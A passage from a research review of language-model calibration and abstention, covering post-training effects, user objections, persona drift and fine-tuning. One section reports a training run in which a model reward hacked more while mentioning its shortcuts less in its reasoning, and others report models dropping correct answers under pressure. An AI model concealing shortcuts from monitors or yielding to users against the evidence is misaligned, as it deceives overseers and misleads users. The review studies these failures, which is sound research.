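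This too is compatible with tracking consistency, because a model that has learned a fact will tend to give the same answer each time. A sharper experiment would be to teach a model some false claims about real things and then ask it whether it knows the answers to questions about them. A model that tracked consistency would say yes as readily for the false claims as for true ones.

### How ordinary post-training shifts confidence

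Consistency is a good guide to whether an answer is right only if a model's wrong answers tend to vary. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that ordinary post-training can make them vary less. The study compared five base models with their chat versions on 22,267 trivia questions and counted wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 95%. These confident errors were 10 to 35 times as common in the chat versions.

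Someone who trusts only confident answers would be misled more often by the chat version of Mistral 7B than by the base version. The base version gave 2,475 answers with more than 95% confidence, and 4% of them were wrong. The chat version gave 5,499, and 25% of them were wrong. The size of the increase is uncertain, because Qwen3-8B showed a 35-fold rise in the main comparison and a 10-fold rise in another experiment on the same questions.

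The chat format explains only part of the increase. Removing it reduced the chat version of Mistral's confident errors from 1,630 to 864, still far more than the base model's 63. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe another effect of the conversational setting, in which chat models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when it comes from the user.

Huang and colleagues also followed one line of Llama 3.1 8B models through post-training. Training on example answers concentrated the model's probability on fewer first tokens. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two replies, then widened the lead of the most likely answer. The usual method does not limit that lead, even when the model has little basis for its choice. Adding a limit that depends on the model's uncertainty reduced confident errors in Mistral by up to 35.3% compared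 with the usual method.

When the researchers sampled ten new answers to the questions behind these confident errors, the models kept giving the same false name in 68.4% of cases. Semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 in base models but only 0.51 in chat models. This is much worse than Farquhar and colleagues found, and the fairly low sampling temperature may have made the answers more alike. But if the effect is general, post-training weakens the signal that transfers best to new subjects.

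Post-training for reasoning also changes *when* confidence is informative. Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, trained three versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same mathematical problems:

- One copied correct solutions from a stronger model.
- One received a reward for each right answer.
- One wrote its own solutions while the stronger model supplied better probabilities for each token, a method called on-policy distillation.

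Researchers measured confidence by how concentrated the probabilities for the next token were. They tested whether confidence measured before the model began to reason predicted which problems it would solve. To test confidence after reasoning, they sampled many solutions and checked whether a vote among the most confident tenth gave better answers than a vote among all of them.

| Version | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, all solutions vote | Accuracy, most confident 10% vote |
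|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Copied solutions | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reward for right answers | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

Rewarding right answers made early confidence misleading, as the model tended to be more confident before problems it failed than before those it solved (AUROC 0.320). Once it had finished reasoning, its confidence was the most useful of the three. Distillation had the opposite effect, and late in its reasoning the distilled model became more confident in its wrong solutions than in its right ones. A rule for abstaining that was based on one model's early confidence could therefore do harm when applied to a model trained differently.

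These figures average four tests, three of which are small competitions, although the largest test shows the same contrast in early confidence (0.255 for the rewarded model and 0.734 for the distilled one). Early confidence covers only the first token of the reasoning, so it may partly reflect whether a model has a stock way to begin.

### Separate reports and hidden shortcuts

OpenAI has experimented with training a model to report on its own answers. After replying, the model writes a separate "confession" about whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the confession only for honesty and scores the original reply independently, so admitting a fault does not lower the reply's score.

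The separation removes a reason to hide faults, but it doesn't help a model find them. A model can often tell that it broke an instruction by rereading its reply. But if it has the wrong birthday for someone and would give the same date every time, rereading won't reveal the error. This may be why, as Yona and colleagues point out, the training did not lead models to confess to factual errors.

Penalising what a model admits can make its reports less honest. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not used for any product, in which a penalty for *reward hacking* (earning reward without properly doing the task) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent during training, while signs of it in the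 model's solutions rose by 26%.

The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, this share stayed about the same, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the rise. The model still mentioned most of its shortcuts at the end, but anyone counting shortcuts from its reasoning would have seen an improvement while the behaviour got worse.

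The experiment concerned shortcuts, not factual errors, but training on expressions of doubt carries a similar risk. If raters prefer reasoning without "I'm not sure", a model can satisfy them by leaving out the phrase and guessing as often as before. RLCR guards against this by checking the model's stated confidence against whether its answer was right, which requires knowing the right answer.

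## Whether the behaviour lasts under pressure, in long conversations and after further training

A model that has learned to express doubt at the right moments can lose the habit. To be stable, the habit would have to last when a user objects to a correct answer, when a conversation runs long, when a prompt pushes the model into another role or set of assumptions, and when a developer trains the model further for an unrelated task.

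### When a user objects

In *Certainty robustness*, Saadat and Nemzer (2026) gave four models from 2025 the same 200 mathematics and reasoning questions, then replied to each answer with "Are you sure?" and, in a separate copy of the conversation, with "You are wrong!" Neither reply contains information about the problem, so a good model should check its work, fix some mistakes and keep its correct answers.

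| Model | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | Wrong answers fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 of 169 | 7 of 31 | 14 of 169 | 11 of 31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 of 131 | 10 of 69 | 93 of 131 | 11 of 69 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 of 133 | 6 of 67 | 30 of 133 | 11 of 67 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6 of 73 | 12 of 127 | 14 of 73 | 18 of 127 |

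Claude abandoned 71% of its correct answers when told it was wrong, but only 7% when asked if it was sure. GPT-5.2 abandoned 23% when told it was wrong and 54% when asked if it was sure. If both models had been weighing the objection against their confidence, both should have abandoned more answers after the blunter objection. The opposite patterns suggest that each model had learned its own response to these phrases.

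Gemini gave way least often, but this is weak evidence of self-knowledge. Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model for a confidence figure out of 100, which they added to its score if the answer was right and subtracted if it was wrong. Gemini had the highest total, 13,795. But with 169 right answers and 31 wrong ones, it would have scored 13,800 by stating 100 every time, so its confidence figures may hardly have distinguished right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude both scored higher than they would have by always stating 100, yet they gave way far more often.

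Objections to a model's answer usually combine a claim that it is wrong with a suggested alternative. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) studied the two separately, mainly in Qwen2.5-7B, which answered 119 of 200 trivia questions correctly.

| User's reply | Right answers lost, of 119 | Wrong answers fixed, of 81 |
|---|---|---|
| "Again, briefly." | 12 | 4 |
| "I think that's wrong" | 71 | 12 |
| A wrong answer, with no comment | 77 | 1 |
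| A wrong answer, saying the model is mistaken | 30 | 0 |
| The right answer, with no comment | 10 | 57 |
| The right answer, saying the model is mistaken | 15 | 65 |

After the bare objection, the model lost 60% of its right answers and corrected 15% of its wrong ones. When the user only named an answer, the model adopted it about as often when it was wrong (65%) as when it was right (70%). When the user also said the model was mistaken, the model was more selective, adopting 25% of the wrong answers and 80% of the right ones, but the experiment can't explain why. Most of the right answers counted as lost in the last row are marking errors.

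When the user argued for a wrong answer, Qwen's judgement of its answers held up better than their accuracy. P(True) for its current answer had an AUROC of 0.85 before the objection and 0.86 afterwards. When the model switched from a right answer to a wrong one, its P(True) fell by 0.85 on average, so it had adopted answers that it still rated as probably false. The AUROC of the answer's token probabilities fell from 0.85 to 0.63 over the same exchange, and that of a probe trained before the objection fell from 0.85 to 0.65. These results are exploratory and come from one small model, but they suggest that giving way can be recognised by checking whether the model's answer has changed without a change in its estimate of what is true.

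### When a change of mind is justified

A model that never changed its answer would pass any test that counted only how often models gave up correct answers. To tell whether a change is justified, researchers need to know how much weight an objection deserves. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, created a task in which they could calculate this exactly. They asked Gemma 3 12B to choose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 degrees for Ban Pa Sak, and measured its confidence from its token probabilities. They then told it that another model, which they had made up, had picked the other option, and gave that model's supposed accuracy.

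If Gemma's confidence is $c$ and the adviser's accuracy is $a$, then either Gemma is right and the adviser wrong, or the reverse. Bayes' rule gives Gemma's proper confidence in its first answer after the disagreement:

$$\frac{c(1-a)}{c(1-a) + (1-c)a}$$

Suppose the adviser is right 70% of the time and disagrees with Gemma. If Gemma was 90% confident in its answer, its confidence should fall to 0.27/0.34, or about 79%, and it should keep the answer. If it was 60% confident, its confidence should fall to about 39%, and it should switch. In general, a model should switch only when the adviser's accuracy exceeds the model's initial confidence.

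Gemma switched answers much too readily when it couldn't see its first answer. With an adviser who was right 70% of the time, it usually switched unless its confidence was above 96%. With an adviser who was right half the time, and whose advice was therefore worthless, the cut-off was 77% when it should have been 50%. On average, disagreement moved Gemma's confidence 2.58 times as far as it should have under Bayes' rule, while agreement moved it only 1.1 times as far. A model that simply deferred to others should have overreacted to both.

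When advice disagreed with its first answer, Gemma switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% of the time if it was visible. Even without advice, seeing the answer raised Gemma's confidence to 21 percentage points above the proper level. The effect disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. On the trivial task of picking the even number from a pair, Gemma usually corrected a wrong answer that the researchers had inserted as its own, so it wasn't just copying what it saw.

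Text attributed to the model can also make it change its answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered an exam question correctly. With no user objecting, the models abandoned between 17.5% (Qwen3.5-35B) and 97.3% (Llama 3.1 8B) of their correct answers, and GPT-5.1 abandoned 23.4%. These rates rose by an average of 7.1 percentage points when the prompt added that the model itself had written the argument in an earlier session. All the models had reasoning turned off. The test included no good arguments for correcting a wrong answer, so it measures only unjustified changes. Together with the results for Gemma, it suggests that models give extra weight to text labelled as their own, whether it supports or contradicts their answer.

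### Confidence over several turns

In many conversations, the user just adds information. Zhang, Yang and colleagues studied this with guessing games in *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions* (2026). In one game, a model received clues to a city, such as "Asia", "inland" and "tropical", and guessed after each clue. As the clues accumulate, the model's confidence should rise in line with its accuracy. In four Llama and Qwen models, average stated confidence and P(True) typically differed from accuracy by 40 to 80 percentage points.

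Some of the rise in confidence came from the conversation getting longer. The researchers replaced the latest clue with an empty exchange, in which the question "Is this a valid hint?" got the answer "Yes". In the city game, the empty exchange raised Qwen2.5-72B's average P(True) from 52% to 67%, while a real clue raised it to 81%. About half of the increase after a real clue could therefore be unrelated to the clue. Llama 3.1 8B showed a similar effect, but the other two models didn't. In a game about everyday objects, empty exchanges more often lowered P(True).

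Zhang, Yang and colleagues sometimes got better results by instead asking the model whether the clues so far left only one possible answer. In Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of "yes" fell from 14% to 3% after an empty exchange and rose to 28% after a real clue. In Qwen2.5-72B, it fell by about the same amount after a real clue as after an empty exchange.

Confidence also depended on how the clues were presented. When the researchers put them all into one summary, accuracy barely changed, but Llama 3.1 8B's average P(True) in the city game fell from 81% to 52%. A rule that made this model abstain when P(True) was below 70%, for example, could give very different results depending on whether the user supplied the facts one at a time or all at once. The games lasted only seven or eight turns on average, so they can't show what happens over hundreds of turns.

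Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Should Be Calibrated More Than One Turn Deep*, tested Llama 3.1 8B on trivia and found that one persuasive message from the user raised the calibration error of its token probabilities from 0.064 to 0.264, mainly because the model became overconfident. The researchers then trained a small separate network to estimate confidence from the model's activations at each turn, which cut the error after persuasion to 0.023. But the Brier score for the whole conversation improved only from 0.222 to 0.200. This suggests that the network mostly adjusted the general level of confidence and did much less to separate right answers from wrong ones.

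### Changes of persona

A long conversation can also change the character that a model plays. Researchers can track such changes with *persona vectors*, which Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced in 2025. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers start with a written description of a trait, collect replies that show the trait and replies that don't, and subtract the second group's average activations from the first's. The result is a direction for the trait, which they can use to monitor the trait or suppress it by steering.

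In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) used a similar method to locate the whole character of a helpful assistant. They told three open models to play 275 roles, including a consultant, a pirate and a ghost. They recorded the models' average activations as they answered questions in each role, and again as they answered the same questions normally. The Assistant Axis is the difference between the normal average and the average over all the roles. High values mean a model is close to its usual character.

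To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns and recorded the tested model's position on the axis at each turn. The model stayed close to its usual character when helping with code or writing, but moved away when the user described emotional troubles or pressed it about its own nature. The user's latest message predicted the model's position well (explaining 53% to 77% of the variation) but predicted poorly how far the model had moved since its previous reply. A model's position may therefore depend more on what the user has just said than on the length of the conversation.

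Lu and colleagues prevented drift with *activation capping*, which sets a minimum position on the axis:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - v\,\min(h \cdot v - \tau,\ 0)$$

Here $h$ is the model's activations in one layer, $v$ is a unit vector along the axis, and $\tau$ is the minimum position along it. If the activations are at position 2 and the minimum is 5, the formula adds $3v$ to move them to 5. If they are at 7, it changes nothing. Applying this in 8 of Qwen 3 32B's 64 layers, and in 16 of Llama 3.3 70B's 80, cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that exploit role-play.

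After capping, the models did about as well as before on tests of following instructions, general knowledge, school mathematics and emotional intelligence. None of these tests measures calibration or abstention, so it is untested whether capping would keep a model's expressions of doubt steady. The traits that Chen and colleagues studied included a tendency to make up facts, which is close to a failure to abstain. But a model could make up fewer facts just by declining to answer more often, so suppressing that trait wouldn't establish that the model's doubt matched its errors. Capping also preserves the usual character's habits, so if that character guesses when it doesn't know, capping could make the guessing more stable.

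### Changed assumptions

A prompt can change what a model is supposed to accept as true without changing the model's character. In *Representational and Behavioral Stability of Truth in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested the effect with a method called P-StaT. They used statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, some of which are neither true nor false of the real world. "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean" comes from a well-known cartoon, while "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates" uses names that the researchers expected no model to have seen.

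They gave 16 open models 100 statements of one of these kinds to believe, then asked about unrelated true statements. A stable model should still accept the true statements it had accepted before. After the unfamiliar inventions about cities, the models stopped accepting 59% of the true statements they had accepted before. That was 36.3% of all the true statements, since they had accepted only about 61% to begin with. After familiar fiction, they stopped accepting 43% of those they had accepted before. The experiment had no comparison with 100 ordinary statements, so part of both effects may come from putting any long list before the question.

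Dies and colleagues also trained a probe on the models' activations to recognise true statements, then retrained it with the unfamiliar inventions labelled as true. For word meanings, the first probe accepted and the second rejected 32.7% of all the true statements. When the researchers relabelled familiar fiction instead, the figure was only 4.1%. The activations were the same for both probes, so this measures how closely the inventions resemble facts inside the model, not a change in the model itself. Apparently, "Dostab is a scencer" is represented more like an obscure dictionary entry than a line from a famous story is.

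### After training for another purpose

Developers often fine-tune a finished assistant for a narrower job, using examples that always contain an answer. The model may then learn to always give one. *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) reports that models fine-tuned on a particular subject admitted ignorance much less often. Yet probes trained on the fine-tuned models could still identify which questions the models could answer. After just 60 further training steps on examples of honest answers, much of the lost behaviour returned.

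The quick recovery suggests that fine-tuning weakened the link between the signal and the behaviour without destroying the signal. The evidence would be stronger if a model that had never learned to admit ignorance needed many more steps.

*SEAT* (2025) describes a case where the signal itself seemed to disappear. Llama 3 8B normally declined questions about invented people, and its activations differed between those questions and ones it could answer. After the researchers trained it on a set of new facts, it answered both kinds confidently and the difference in activations was gone. The two findings may differ because the training data did. The signal may also have moved, in which case a newly trained probe could still find it even if comparing activations no longer showed a clear separation.

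Models are often trained for other purposes, such as reasoning, and this can weaken the behaviour. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that rewarding models for solving problems could reduce how often they declined unanswerable ones by more than 80%. Replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable mathematics restored much of their tendency to decline, with little loss of accuracy. Kirichenko and colleagues found that letting the reasoning model s1.1 think for longer made it more accurate on answerable problems. The extra thinking didn't help it abstain on one set of unanswerable problems and made it worse at abstaining on another, even though its developers had trained it to write "Wait" and criticise its own work.

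The problem has continued in newer models. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (2026) compares seven reasoning models with versions trained only to follow instructions, and attributes the reasoning models' weaker abstention to their training for reasoning. These models often identified the missing information early on but answered anyway, so they had evidently kept the ability to notice it. Rewarding shorter reasoning improved their abstention.

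Further training can also make a model's stated confidence less reliable. In one setting in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning worsened the Brier score of a model's stated confidence by 14.7 points out of 100 on questions about common misconceptions. A gentler training method worsened it by 9.1 points. The Brier score also depends on how many answers are right, so some of the decline may reflect lost knowledge.

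An outside check can also fail simply because further training changes the model and the check's old settings no longer suit it. *Continual Calibration* (2026) studies a rule that returns a set of possible answers, with a threshold chosen so that the set contains the right one a fixed share of the time. After several rounds of fine-tuning, the sets missed the right answer more often than intended, even while the model's accuracy held up. Resetting the threshold with stored examples from earlier tasks typically brought the rule back to within two percentage points of its target. This doesn't require retraining the model, but a developer must first notice that the check is failing.

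### An experiment to identify a stable mode

Researchers have mostly tested the effects of pressure, long conversations and further training separately, on different models and questions. To show that the behaviour lasts, they would need to test one model under all three.

The wording of the questions should not reveal whether the model can answer them. Researchers could invent 800 facts, teach half to one copy of a model and the other half to a second copy, then ask both copies about all of them, so that only one copy could answer each question. A second set could pair complete questions with versions that lack a detail needed to answer them. If the researchers also trained the model to abstain, they should leave some subjects out of that training to test whether the behaviour transfers to them.

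They would ask each question with no cue, with a caution cue ("Some of these questions can't be answered") and with a confidence cue ("You are an expert, so answer directly"). They would also ask for the model's best guess in a fresh conversation, to find out whether an answer it withheld would have been right.

The number of abstentions alone would be misleading, because a cue can make the model abstain more often without making it better at choosing which answers to withhold. Suppose the model withholds 40% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones without a cue, and 90% and 60% with the caution cue. The difference between the rates for wrong and right answers is 30 percentage points in both cases. With 400 right and 400 wrong answers, chance could move that difference by about 7 points in either direction.

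The researchers would then repeat the test after three kinds of objection: one that gives no reason, one that argues for a wrong answer, and one that gives good evidence for the right answer. They would also ask the model to answer again without objecting, to measure how much its answers vary anyway. Finally, they would repeat the test after a long stretch of unrelated conversation, with the model in a different persona, and after fine-tuning it to do something else, such as summarising reports.

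Each time, researchers would measure the internal signal with both the original probe and a newly trained one. If only the new probe worked, the signal would have moved. They would also remove the signal at its ordinary strength, or replace it with the signal from a question the model can answer. They would then compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction. They should identify the signal using answers given when the model couldn't abstain, so that they don't mistake willingness to abstain for the signal.

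The three grades of behaviour predict different results:

| Test | Elicitable tendency | Trained disposition | Built-in mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | Answers almost everything | Withholds more wrong answers than right ones | Withholds more wrong answers than right ones |
| Caution or confidence cue | Abstains much more or much less | Changes little | Applies the same rule, though the cue may alter the activations it uses |
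| New subjects | Still needs the cue | Works if training taught it to use a general signal | Works as far as its detector transfers |
| Empty objection | Gives way, treating the objection as another cue | May give way if training included no objections | Holds if the rule also governs changes of answer |
| Unrelated fine-tuning | Had no default to lose, and may still respond to the cue | May fade, then return after brief retraining | Keeps running, but may need a new threshold |
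| Internal signal removed | Chooses worse under the cue only if the cue had brought out real self-knowledge | Chooses worse if the habit depends on the signal | Fails if it uses the signal, but not if it uses an outside source |

A trained disposition would count as a stable mode if the model kept selectively withholding wrong answers through every change of cue, subject, conversation and training, but stopped doing so when researchers removed the signal. A built-in mechanism that used the signal could meet the same standard. A mechanism that instead checked answers against a search engine might be just as dependable, but its success wouldn't depend on the model recognising its own ignorance.

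Researchers should report results separately for missing facts, incomplete questions and errors in the model's own text, because a model might handle pressure well in one case and badly in another. For example, it might keep asking for a dog's weight when the question depends on it, even if the user pushes hard for an answer, but abandon a correct date as soon as someone asks whether it is sure.
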